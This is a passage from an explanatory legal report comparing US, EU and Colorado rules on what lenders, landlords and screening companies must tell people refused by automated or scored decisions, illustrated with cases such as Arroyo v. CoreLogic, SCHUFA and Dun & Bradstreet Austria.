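The other insurer, Safeco, had sent no notices to new customers because it believed that a first price could not be an increase. The Court disagreed but held that Safeco's mistake was not wilful. A company that breaks the Act negligently owes only actual damages, but one that breaks it wilfully can owe each person between $100 and $1,000 without proof of loss, plus punitive damages. Wilful violations include reckless ones, in which the company runs a substantially greater risk of breaking the law than it would through a merely careless reading. Safeco was not reckless, because its reading had some basis in an unclear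 text and neither an appeals court nor the FTC had given authoritative guidance against it. This standard favours companies with new technology, since courts and agencies have had the least time to give guidance on that technology.

### Who may sue

Most people can no longer bring a claim like Edo's. In 2003, Congress added a paragraph near the end of section 1681m of the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which contains the notice duties, barring private suits over "this section." Thelma Perry, who sued over the small print in a credit card offer, argued that the bar covered only the subsection it appeared in. The Seventh Circuit held in *Perry v. First National Bank* (2006) that it covers all of section 1681m, and listed fourteen trial court decisions that agreed and one that did not. On this reading, only government agencies can enforce the duty to tell someone that a credit report counted against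 her.

Applicants can sue lenders under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Fifth Circuit explained in *Fischl* that they can recover for financial loss, damage to their credit reputation and distress, and can seek punitive damages if the lender acted recklessly or maliciously.

To sue in federal court, though, people must also show that the violation caused them concrete harm. The U.S. Supreme Court made this harder in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit bureau, had flagged thousands of people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. All 8,185 people in the lawsuit complained that the letters TransUnion sent them about the matches were badly formatted. The Court dismissed these complaints for everyone except Sergio Ramirez, because the others had not shown that the format harmed them.

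A claim over a vague adverse-action notice could face the same objection. Fischl got his credit report on the day GMAC's letter arrived, and soon afterwards borrowed $12,000 from a bank at a lower rate. He might struggle to show concrete harm today, unless his distress was enough. An applicant with an undiscovered error in her file has suffered more, but unless the lender gives a proper reason, she may never find the evidence. She may still be able to sue in state court, since state courts do not have to apply the federal rule on standing.

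People who never applied for credit are even less likely to win such cases. Erik Robinson, who represented himself, sued the online lender Upstart after finding that it had pulled his credit report sixteen times. He claimed, among other things, that he had never received reasons for a refusal. In *Robinson v. Upstart Holdings* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed that claim because he had not applied to Upstart for a loan and so could not have been harmed by the lack of an explanation. The court did not decide whether an applicant who receives no reasons has suffered the kind of harm that allows a federal suit.

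In February 2026, New York federal judge Brian Cogan dismissed a suit by a woman who had not applied for credit because she thought applying would be futile. Her credit file showed a defaulted student loan that she said someone had opened without her consent. The court found no concrete harm in an error that the credit bureaus had not shared with anyone, according to Orrick's *Judge dismisses FCRA credit reporting dispute, rejects ‘futility exception’* (2026).

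### False reasons

Regulators do not have to show that they themselves were harmed, and they can demand a lender's internal records. This matters most when a stated reason is specific and plausible but false, because the applicant has little way to tell that it is false.

The CFPB's case against Citibank is the clearest example. In November 2023, it ordered the bank to pay $25.9 million over its treatment of people who applied for store-branded credit cards. The CFPB found that employees had singled out applicants they took to be Armenian American, partly by looking for surnames ending in "-ian" and "-yan", and had then given false reasons for refusing them. Congress had expected the duty to explain to deter discrimination, but the false reasons let employees get around it, and an applicant who compared her letter with the official checklist would have seen nothing wrong.

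In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student lender that used AI models to assess applicants. The state mainly alleged that Earnest had not done enough to prevent its models from disadvantaging Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants, but it also alleged that Earnest gave inaccurate reasons in some of its notices. Because Earnest settled, no court decided how to test whether the reasons given for a model's decision are accurate.

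### Why these cases say little about complex models

In the lawsuits over wording, the courts could find out why the company had acted. GMAC's credit supervisor had made the decision himself, South Central Bell's supervisor described the rule that flagged late payers, and the kinds of account that J.C. Penney's formula favored were known. The judges only had to compare each notice with a basis for the decision that nobody seriously disputed.

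With a complex model, the parties may disagree about that basis. Suppose a lender's software attributes a refusal mainly to an applicant's credit history, while her expert uses another method and attributes it mainly to her occupation. A misleading reason would still be unlawful under *Fischl*, but a court would first have to decide which method describes the model correctly. *Higgins* contains no test for that, and the test in *Safeco* covers only whether a report made a difference, not how to rank the factors that did. Robinson's suit against Upstart, which built its business on machine-learning models, ended without the court examining any of them.

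## What must a landlord or tenant-screening company explain?

A private landlord in the United States can usually turn an applicant down without giving a reason. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 forbids refusals based on race, colour, religion, sex, disability, national origin or having children, but it imposes no general duty to explain a refusal. Regulation B doesn't impose one either, because it covers only credit, and the Seventh Circuit held in *Laramore v. Ritchie Realty Management Co.* (2005) that an ordinary residential lease is not credit.

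Private renters therefore depend mostly on the Fair Credit Reporting Act. It covers tenant-screening companies, which sell landlords reports on applicants' credit, evictions and criminal records. A landlord who rejects an applicant because of such a report must name the company, as a lender must name the credit bureau, but doesn't have to say what in the report counted against the applicant. Rejected borrowers were in roughly the same position before 1976. If the landlord sends no notice at all, the applicant generally can't sue over that, because most courts follow the interpretation of the Act in *Perry*.

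A landlord who doesn't use a report has to explain even less. If he calls a former landlord or searches for the applicant's name online, federal law generally lets him reject her without notice or explanation. The right to ask about information from other outside sources applies to credit, not housing. The letting agent looked people up online for its own client, so the woman who lost the flat would probably have had no right to a notice.

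### Where landlords do owe reasons

A public housing agency that finds an applicant ineligible must promptly tell her the basis for its decision and give her an informal hearing if she asks for one. Before it acts on a criminal record, it must give her a copy and let her dispute both the record's accuracy and its relevance. The right to dispute relevance matters because a correct record can still be a poor reason to refuse someone. The Fair Credit Reporting Act lets her dispute only whether the information is accurate and complete.

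Private owners in several federal rent-subsidy programmes must also give rejected applicants written reasons and offer to meet them. An agency that denies someone a housing voucher, which pays part of the rent in a privately owned home, must give her a brief statement of reasons and an informal review. These requirements do not apply to a landlord who turns down a voucher holder.

A few states require private landlords to give reasons for rejecting an applicant. In Oregon, a landlord must give at least one reason in writing if the applicant paid a screening charge or asks in writing. The landlord can tick a box on a form, and the statute's suggested entries include insufficient income and no reference from a previous landlord. Washington State also requires written reasons, but most of the boxes on its statutory form give only the source of the information, such as "information received in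 a criminal record". An applicant who gets that answer knows which part of her past to check, but not which record the landlord found or why it disqualified her.

### A record without its details

In April 2016, Carmen Arroyo asked to move to a larger apartment in her building in Windham, Connecticut, so her son Mikhail could live with her. An accident had left him unable to walk or talk. The building's manager, WinnResidential, checked Mikhail using CrimSAFE, a product of the screening company CoreLogic, and refused him.

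The U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut's *Memorandum of Decision and Order* (2023) describes how CrimSAFE worked. For each combination of 36 types of offence and four levels of seriousness, from a felony conviction down to a minor charge, the landlord entered the number of years a record should count. CrimSAFE then searched more than half a billion records and reported only those that met the landlord's criteria. In one pool of applicants, CoreLogic's unfiltered product found records for 14%, while CrimSAFE reported records for 6%.

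WinnResidential had hidden the details from staff in its buildings because executives feared that leasing commissions might sway them. The property manager saw only the words "Record(s) Found", a mention of a criminal court action in Pennsylvania, and an instruction to check that the record applied to Mikhail and to follow company policy. She could not see the offence, so she had little to check. She told Arroyo that Mikhail's application had failed and gave her CoreLogic's phone number on a sticky note.

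WinnResidential also produced an adverse-action letter, which Arroyo never received. It would not have helped her much, because it stated that information from CoreLogic "may have influenced our decision in whole or in part" and that CoreLogic could not provide specific reasons.

Arroyo spent months asking both companies. CoreLogic first wanted a power of attorney, which Mikhail could not grant. It later agreed to accept the certificate that made her his conservator, or legal guardian, but only with a visible court seal, which her copies did not show. In December 2016, after a local fair-housing group stepped in, she learned from WinnResidential that the record was a pending shoplifting charge. She got the charge withdrawn by April 2017. WinnResidential admitted Mikhail that June, fourteen months after refusing him, and paid $50,000 to settle a discrimination complaint.

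Three weeks before the refusal, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) had issued guidance that a landlord could not justify excluding people over arrests that had not led to a conviction. Arroyo could not make that argument while nobody would tell her that her son's record was only a charge.

WinnResidential told the state's human rights commission that it was "not privy to the exact details" of refusals and trusted CoreLogic's results. The District Court found that the claim about access was not true of the whole company, because WinnResidential's executives could open the full record.

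| | What they knew about the refusal |
|---|---|
| Carmen Arroyo | That WinnResidential had refused her son, and CoreLogic's phone number |
| Property manager | That CrimSAFE had found a Pennsylvania court record |
| WinnResidential's executives | The company's criteria and, if they looked, the offence and the state of the case |
| CoreLogic | The record, how it had classified the offence, and the landlord's settings, but not how the landlord would weigh the record |

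The landlord could therefore have given the reason, but it had withheld the information from the employee who dealt with the applicant. Even the executives' version named only the offence, not which of the 36 types CoreLogic had assigned it to, so they would have had to work out which of their own settings had produced the match.

### Whether the vendor is responsible

Arroyo and the Connecticut Fair Housing Center sued CoreLogic, mainly claiming that CrimSAFE disproportionately excluded Black and Hispanic applicants from housing. The District Court rejected this claim in July 2023 after a ten-day trial. WinnResidential had chosen which records mattered, who could read them and whom to refuse. CoreLogic's marketing had promised landlords an "accept/decline leasing decision" and relief from interpreting criminal records, but the court gave more weight to the company's training and contracts,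 which left the decision to the landlord. However, the court found that CoreLogic had broken the Fair Credit Reporting Act by demanding a document that Arroyo could not get, and awarded $1,000 plus treble punitive damages.

In *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* (2026), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit ruled for CoreLogic on both points. It held that a screening company can be liable under the Fair Housing Act only if its conduct directly causes the loss of housing. CoreLogic's product did not directly cause the refusal, because WinnResidential made its own choices in between. The court reversed the damages award because Arroyo had not sent a valid certificate even after CoreLogic told her what it needed. It also dismissed the Center's claim because an advocacy group cannot create an injury for itself by spending money to oppose a product.

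The reasoning on causation is persuasive for a filter that applies the landlord's own criteria, but it is less clear what would happen if the vendor set them. Arroyo compared WinnResidential to an employer who fires someone based on a biased supervisor's report. The Second Circuit rejected the comparison because the landlord was not "acting as a mere conduit" for CoreLogic's policies. A landlord who refuses everyone below a vendor-designed score looks much more like a conduit.

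A footnote in the decision helps people who need an explanation so that they can correct something. CoreLogic argued that Mikhail had no right to sue because the late disclosure had not harmed him. The court disagreed, because his mother, Arroyo, could have got the charge dismissed sooner if she had seen the file. That is the kind of concrete harm the Supreme Court required in *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, although Arroyo could show it only because she eventually found out about the charge.

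### A score without reasons

In 2021, Mary Louis, a Black woman looking for an apartment in Massachusetts, was told by email that a "third-party service" had denied her tenancy, according to Fortune (2024). The service included a score from the screening company SafeRent Solutions. Louis became the lead plaintiff in a class action for applicants with housing vouchers, which alleged that the scores discriminated by race and income.

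The case differs from Arroyo's because SafeRent controlled the formula. Cohen Milstein, a law firm that represented the applicants, says landlords could not adjust a SafeRent score or make it account for a voucher. The formula ignored vouchers, although housing authorities pay on average more than 73% of a voucher holder's rent directly to the landlord. If that is right, the score treated an applicant as responsible for rent that the housing authority would mostly pay. A landlord who received only the score could not have explained to her that it ignored her voucher.

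She might not have learned it from SafeRent either. The Fair Credit Reporting Act gives people a right to a copy of their file, but that right does not cover risk scores. The Act also requires disclosure of a credit score and its key factors, but it defines a credit score as a prediction of how someone will handle credit, so a score that predicts how someone will behave as a tenant may not qualify.

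SafeRent agreed to pay about $2.3 million without admitting fault, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Final Approval Order* (2024) made the settlement final in November 2024. For five years, SafeRent may not include a score, or a recommendation based on one, in its reports on voucher holders. According to Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent’s $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024), a landlord who wants a score must certify that the applicant does not currently have a voucher.

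These terms remove the score instead of explaining it. That is probably better for voucher holders than a letter listing the factors in a formula that left out their main source of rent. But other applicants can still receive an unexplained score. Because the parties settled, the court also never finally decided whether SafeRent's score was a direct enough cause of Louis's rejection.

### When the report is wrong

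In October 2023, the FTC and the CFPB took joint action against TransUnion and its rental-screening subsidiary. The FTC alleged that their reports listed a single eviction case as several and omitted dismissals that were months or years old. Some reports labeled the sum a landlord had claimed "Judgment Amount", as if a court had awarded it. Others included sealed court records.

TransUnion had bought the eviction records from another company, LexisNexis Risk, and often did not tell renters who had supplied the records in their files. A landlord who refused someone over two evictions could therefore give the real reason for the refusal, even though it was based on an error in LexisNexis Risk's records. To correct the error at its source, the renter would have to identify LexisNexis Risk, which neither the landlord nor the notice had mentioned.

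The companies settled without admitting or denying the allegations. They had to pay $11 million to renters and a $4 million penalty, according to the CFPB's *TransUnion Rental Screening Solutions, Inc. and Trans Union LLC*. The renters eligible for money included people TransUnion had advised landlords to reject because of an eviction case with no recorded outcome.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgment* (2023) also requires TransUnion's subsidiary to give any renter who asks everything it might give a landlord, which should include any recommendation. The subsidiary must publish a sample refusal letter that prompts the landlord to attach the report and state the principal reasons. Stating those reasons is the central requirement of a lender's notice, but here it is only a suggestion, because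 the order does not bind landlords and they can use a different letter.

### HUD's guidance and the disparate-impact rule

HUD (2024) went further in its April 29, 2024 guidance on tenant screening. It accepted that landlords have a legitimate interest in choosing tenants who will pay the rent, but it wanted refusal letters to give as much detail as possible on every reason, including which standard the applicant had missed and how, and to attach all the records the landlord had relied on. It said screening companies should stop issuing grades and recommendations without the details behind them, and landlords should make their own decision even when a report recommended a refusal. It also recommended using more interpretable models instead of complex ones, especially where this would not meaningfully reduce accuracy or fairness.

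A letter that met this standard would have told Arroyo about the shoplifting charge on the first day. HUD also wrote in the guidance that it knew of no study showing that credit scores accurately predict a successful tenancy, according to NCLC's *New Guidance Suggests Remedies for Tenant Screening Practices*. HUD cited research in which 22% of eviction records were ambiguous about the outcome or misrepresented the tenant's history. A landlord could therefore accurately give "low credit score" as the reason for a refusal even if the score was a poor predictor of whether the applicant would have paid the rent.

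The screening guidance was never binding, and its standing is now uncertain. HUD seems not to have formally withdrawn it. HUD's *Notification of Withdrawal of Fair Housing and Equal Opportunity Guidance Documents* (2026) lists eight documents, including guidance on digital housing advertisements issued the same day as the screening guidance, but not the screening guidance itself. *HUD Publishes Federal Register Notice Announcing Withdrawal of Additional Agency Guidance Documents* (Williams, 2026) lists thirteen more withdrawals, including the 2016 guidance on criminal records that would have helped Arroyo, and also omits the screening guidance. However, HUD is still reviewing its remaining guidance, and a landlord has little reason to expect HUD to press him to follow the screening guidance.

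HUD is also trying to remove its 2013 rule on disparate impact, the housing counterpart of the effects test that the CFPB deleted from Regulation B. Under the rule, once an applicant shows that a screening policy has a discriminatory effect, the landlord or vendor must justify the policy in court, which the Fair Credit Reporting Act does not require. But the justification concerns the policy as a whole and comes years too late to help the applicant get the apartment.

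In January 2026, HUD (2026) proposed to delete these regulations. Georgetown Law's *What HUD’s Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* notes that the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act itself allows disparate-impact claims. People could therefore still sue, but judges would have to work out the details of the test without the rule. The change still appeared to be pending in September, when fourteen state attorneys general announced that they would keep enforcing civil rights laws, including those on housing. NFHA (2026), which is also suing over Regulation B, welcomed their guidance.

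### Reasons divided between two companies

Suppose a landlord requires a screening score of at least 60 and an applicant gets 52. The vendor's formula took off 15 points for an eviction case that a court had dismissed. Without that error she would have scored 67 and passed.

The landlord knows his minimum and her score, so he can tell her that she fell eight points short. The vendor knows about the 15 points, but it may not know the landlord's minimum or whether he makes exceptions. She needs to know about both the shortfall and the 15 points to see that she lost the apartment because of the error, and federal law does not require the landlord or the vendor to combine these facts for her. If she asks for her file, she can find the eviction case and dispute it, but she may not learn that it caused the denial.

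A lender using the same software would have to get the reasons from the vendor, because Regulation B makes the lender responsible for stating them no matter who built the model. A screening contract can also make a landlord responsible for a decision, but without giving him the reasons. WinnResidential's contract made it solely responsible for using CoreLogic's reports lawfully, though with CrimSAFE its executives could at least open and read the record. A landlord who buys only a score may be unable to explain a decision for which he has accepted responsibility.

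## What does European law count as a meaningful explanation?

In the European Union, people who are refused a flat, a loan or a phone contract can turn to the same law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It has applied since 2018 and governs what organisations do with personal data, so it can cover both a company that only supplies a score and the company that uses it.

Under Articles 13 and 14, a company that obtains someone's data, from her or from elsewhere, must tell her if it uses the data to make automated decisions. If it does, it must also give her "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the consequences for her. Article 15 lets her request this information later. The company has a month to answer, or up to three months if the request is complex.

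Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. A company may still make such a decision if a contract requires it, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

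The GDPR mentions an explanation of a decision only in recital 71, a paragraph of its preamble. Courts can use the recital to interpret the articles, but it is not binding by itself.

### The dispute over a right to explanation

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi concluded in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017) that the GDPR gives people no right to an explanation of a particular decision, as distinct from an explanation of how the system works in general. Articles 13 and 14 require information when a company collects the data, before there is any decision to explain, so they can only cover the system in general. Article 15 uses the same words and so, they argued, means the same thing. Lawmakers had also considered putting a right to an explanation in Article 22 but left it in the recital.

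Selbst and Powles replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) that information is meaningful only if the recipient can use it, for example to contest the decision. They also doubted that the two kinds of explanation are separate, because someone who knows how a system works and what data went into it can work out the result. An applicant could do this for Ms Alvarez's three-factor scorecard, but not for a model with thousands of interacting inputs.

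Any right to an explanation would have a large gap. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) points out that the rule on automated decisions covers only those based "solely" on automated processing. A company might try to avoid the rule by having an employee approve each refusal, or by arguing that its software only advises someone else.

### When producing a score counts as a decision

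SCHUFA, a private German credit agency, made the second argument. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, known in the case as OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its method, but refused to reveal the factors or their weights, saying they were trade secrets. It added that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

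CoreLogic won in the United States by disputing who had made the decision, but SCHUFA lost with a similar argument. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a consumer whose score is too low. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, the ruling was the CJEU's first interpretation of Article 22.

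The CJEU was concerned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because banks generally would not have the information. US renters face the same problem. Treating the score as a decision puts the duty to explain it on the company that can do so.

The ruling also affects whether scoring is legal. The CJEU interpreted Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody complains, so an agency whose scores largely determine lending decisions needs to fall under one of the article's three exceptions. The German court doubted that national law provided one, because the relevant statute regulated the use of scores but not their production.

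However, the CJEU did not specify how strongly a lender must rely on a score for the score to count as a decision. An agency could sell the same score to one bank that follows it automatically and another that treats it as minor evidence. Under the court's reasoning, the score would be a decision about the first bank's applicants but perhaps not about the second's. An applicant may not know how her bank uses the score.

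### When human review is only a formality

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had already considered the other way to avoid Article 22 in April 2023, in cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated some drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. It argued that these were not solely automated decisions, because its staff had reviewed the software's findings. The court held that Uber had not shown that this review was much more than a "purely symbolic act", so Article 22 applied and Uber had to explain the deactivations.

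The court also ordered Uber to explain how its software matched drivers with passengers and set fares. Ola had to explain the scores it used to estimate the likelihood of fraud and the earnings profiles that influenced which rides drivers got. The companies argued that these explanations would expose trade secrets, but the court considered it disproportionate to withhold the information from people whose work depended on it. The companies had to tell drivers the main factors and the role each played, but did not have to hand over their algorithms.

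Employers and lenders therefore can't avoid the rule merely by adding a person who approves whatever the software proposes. But a driver can't easily prove that nobody seriously considered his case, so it matters a great deal that the court expected Uber to provide the evidence. Getting the explanation was also difficult. Later in 2023, a lower court in Amsterdam ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply properly in two drivers' cases.

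### What the company has to explain

The CJEU considered what an explanation must contain in a case about a phone contract costing €10 a month. An Austrian mobile operator refused the contract to a customer, known as CK, after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she could not afford it. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency had already told her mainly that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and it replied that trade secrecy protected anything further.

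An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that this was inadequate. The agency told CK nothing more, but Vienna's city council, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had done enough. The information the agency gave her also seemed to be wrong, because it included a score showing that she had very good credit, which is inconsistent with refusing her over €10 a month.

CK went to another court in Vienna, which asked an expert what information she needed. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had given her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the other items.

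The CJEU chose a less technical standard in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), holding that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. This settled the main dispute in favour of Selbst and Powles. Like them, the court reasoned that people cannot effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it.

The company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the person must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how. The complexity of the process does not excuse the company from this duty, which was also the CFPB's position in its withdrawn circular on complex algorithms.

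Neither a mathematical formula alone nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because most people could not understand either. By the same reasoning, giving an affected person an AI agent's complete trajectory would not count as an explanation.

The CJEU suggested that the Vienna court could accept a counterfactual explanation, which would tell CK to what extent different data would have changed the result. Wachter and Mittelstadt, who had denied that the GDPR contained a right to explanation, proposed such explanations with Chris Russell in 2017. Counterfactual explanations are short and do not reveal the formula. But several different changes might each have got CK the contract, and a company that mentions only one can pick whichever embarrasses it least. Some changes would be useless to her as advice, since the data the expert listed included her date of birth and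 sex.

*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), which also uses credit scoring as its example, argues that current methods of generating explanations are inadequate and that the law should interpret "explanation" broadly. It proposes "justifiable AI" instead of explainable AI. The distinction matters in CK's case because even a perfect description of how the agency had scored her would not show that the score was a sensible basis for refusing a €10 contract.

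### Who checks the explanation

The words "actually applied" mean that an explanation must be faithful to the real assessment. The CJEU held that if the agency's real assessment differed from the one it had sent CK, the agency had to explain the difference.

The Vienna court had also asked whether CK must be able to check the explanation herself. It warned that the right would be worthless if companies could give false information without anyone noticing. The expert had wanted her to see other people's scores, but the CJEU did not give her a general right to them. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU ruled out an Austrian law that generally denied access when disclosure would compromise a trade secret.

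This is a sensible way to protect real secrets, but it makes the applicant depend on the skill and persistence of officials. Vienna's city council had accepted an explanation that was inconsistent with the refusal. CK was still waiting for a proper explanation more than five years after she first won in court.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI systems, contains a separate right to an explanation. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on output from a "high-risk" system listed in Annex III. The list includes systems that assess people's credit, screen job applicants or help decide who gets public benefits. The right does not cover the critical infrastructure systems in the list's second point.

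A person can use the right to explanation if a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision, according to the text in *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, a guide by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for the right, argues that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively.

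Article 86 can apply to decisions that are only partly automated. If a loan officer seriously considers an AI system's recommendation and then refuses the loan, the GDPR's right to an explanation may not apply, but Article 86 could. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already give the person the same right.

In another respect it is weaker than the *SCHUFA* ruling, because only the deployer owes the explanation. A phone company could describe how it used a credit agency's score without knowing how the agency calculated it. The list of high-risk systems also omits the letting of private homes, so the woman the letting agent dropped would probably have to rely on the GDPR. That might well help her, since no human took part in the decision and she would not need to show that she had formally applied.

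### Whether Article 86 applies yet

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the EU's AI Act in July 2026. It postponed most of the rules on high-risk systems until December 2027 by delaying Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, but kept August 2, 2026 as the date on which the rest of the Act generally began to apply. The right in Article 86 has formally existed since that date, because the article is in Chapter IX, as the European Commission's *Article 86* page shows, and the amendment did not change it.

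Probably few people can use the Article 86 right to an explanation yet. One reason is that the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's guide *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. A lender could argue that no credit-scoring system is legally high-risk until those rules apply on December 2, 2027. An applicant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already exists.

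The other reason is an exemption for older systems in Article 111, which the amendment reworded. If a high-risk system was on the market before the postponed sections apply, the Act covers the companies that supply or use it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. For Annex III systems, the cut-off appears to be December 2, 2027. A lender could therefore argue that it owes no explanation under Article 86 for any system it uses today, perhaps for years if the design doesn't change significantly. Public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

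The amendment also delayed other duties that would make explanations easier to produce, such as keeping logs and giving deployers the information they need to interpret a system's output.

This amendment altered only the AI Act and two regulations on aviation and machinery, so it left Article 22 of the GDPR unchanged. But it was part of a larger package that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. A separate proposal in that package would amend the GDPR. It would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it, and would make it easier for companies to reject data requests they consider abusive. The second change could matter more for explanations, because the CJEU based the right to an explanation on Article 15, which governs data requests.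 The proposal does not seem to have become law yet.

### One refused phone contract under both systems

Suppose a credit agency scores a customer on three factors and a phone company accepts anyone with at least 60 points. She gets 5 of a possible 30 points for time at her address, 15 of 30 for the age of her bank account and 30 of 40 for her payment record. Her total is 50, so the company refuses her. Suppose also that the US rules on credit notices cover the contract.

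A US notice might give these principal reasons:

> - Length of residence
> - Age of bank account

The European explanation might be:

> We used the time you have lived at your address, the age of your bank account and your payment record. If you had lived at your address for two more years, you would have qualified.

The US notice identifies the two factors on which she lost the most points, but not a change that would have been enough to alter the decision. The European explanation specifies such a change but does not rank the factors, so she would not learn from it that she lost more points for the age of her bank account than for her payment record.

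Suppose her payment record includes someone else's missed payment, which cost her 10 points. Correcting it would get her the contract at once. The US list of reasons omits the payment record, although the notice's credit bureau section would include instructions for checking her report. The European explanation shows that the agency used her payment record, and she can ask for a copy of the data. But it gives no sign that the record is wrong, so she might wait two years instead of having it corrected.

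The two systems also differ in when she gets an explanation and from whom.

| | US notice | GDPR explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes it | The phone company | The credit agency, if the phone company relies strongly on its score |
| Whether she must ask | Only if the notice offers reasons on request | Yes |
| Time limit | 30 days from a complete application, plus 30 from her request if she has to ask | One month from her request, or up to three if it is complex |
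| If an employee really makes the decision | The company still owes reasons | She may have no right to an explanation |

CK would probably have received a US notice within weeks, without a lawsuit. But the notice would not have had to explain why an agency that rated her credit very good had also judged her unable to pay €10 a month.

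## What do the new US state rules on automated decisions add?

From January 1, 2027, a company that uses software to turn someone down for a job, a home or a loan in Colorado will have to tell that person what part the software played. Colorado's law covers many kinds of decision, as the GDPR does, and requires the company to send an explanation without being asked, as US credit law does. California's rules start to apply on the same day but cover fewer decisions.

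Colorado passed its first law on AI decisions in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. The Senate passed the new act 34–1 and the House 57–6, and the governor signed it on May 14, 2026, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The 2024 law would have required companies to assess their systems' impact, run risk-management programmes and take reasonable care, according to Davis Polk, a law firm. The new act drops these duties and protects people mainly by informing them, so how well it protects them depends largely on how much they learn.

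### Which decisions the Colorado act covers

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies to education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care and essential government services. An "adverse outcome" is a decision that denies, ends or materially reduces someone's access to one of these. A decision that gives someone materially worse terms than similar people get also counts, if the terms are likely to limit or delay their access. The act protects anyone whose access or eligibility a company evaluates, even if they haven't applied for anything.

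The act covers automated decision-making technology (ADMT) only if it "materially influences" the decision. This means its output must be more than a minimal factor and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring, ranking or recommending people. Suppose software ranks 200 job applications and a recruiter reads them in order, stopping after the first 40. The applicant in 150th place loses the chance of an interview because of the ranking, even though no one rejects her.

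The act excludes routine scheduling, administrative routing, customer-service triage and workflow management, but only if they do not materially influence someone's access. A company therefore can't rely on the label "scheduling" without checking what the scheduling did, and this will matter for AI agents. The exclusions for advertising, search and fraud prevention have no such condition, so someone whose bank turns her away because its software flags possible fraud may get no explanation under the act.

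### What the act requires

Before using the software, the deployer (the company that uses it to make or shape the decision) must give notice that it does so. A prominent public notice is enough. Within 30 days after a decision with an adverse outcome, it must send the person:

- a plain-language description of the decision and the software's role in it
- instructions for finding out the software's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used
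- an explanation of her rights to correct data and to seek human review

The act does not expressly require the deployer to give its reasons. The deployer could arguably comply by writing, "We did not select you for interview. Software scored your application and a recruiter used the score." The legislature left the details of these disclosures to rules that the attorney general must write.

The person can have incorrect facts corrected, but not opinions, predictions or scores. If software predicts that she will leave a job within six months, she can correct the employment dates behind the prediction but cannot demand a different prediction. She can also ask for human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have authority to change the decision, must consider the primary evidence and must not simply default to the software's output. The reviewer must also have enough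 information to understand the principal factors behind that output, but the act does not expressly give the applicant the same information.

For three years, deployers must keep the records they need to show compliance. These may include version numbers and change logs, but the act does not specifically list the inputs and output for each decision. Without a record of those inputs and outputs, a deployer would struggle to show that an explanation was accurate.

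Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, the office must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation that it can fix, unless the company broke the act knowingly or repeatedly. Terry Fischl could sue GMAC over a vague letter, but a rejected applicant in Colorado can only complain to the attorney general about a breach of the act.

People can still sue under Colorado's discrimination laws, and the act could help them. A developer can be liable if a deployer used its product as intended and the product materially influenced a discriminatory decision. The court divides the fault between the developer and the deployer. CoreLogic successfully argued that it had not directly caused the refusal, but that defence might be harder to make in Colorado. The act also voids contract terms that would protect a company from liability for its own part in the discrimination.

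### Reasons, inferences and scores in the draft rules

The Colorado attorney general's office published its draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* in August 2026. The rules would require the "principal reason(s)" for an adverse outcome, and much of their wording follows federal credit law.

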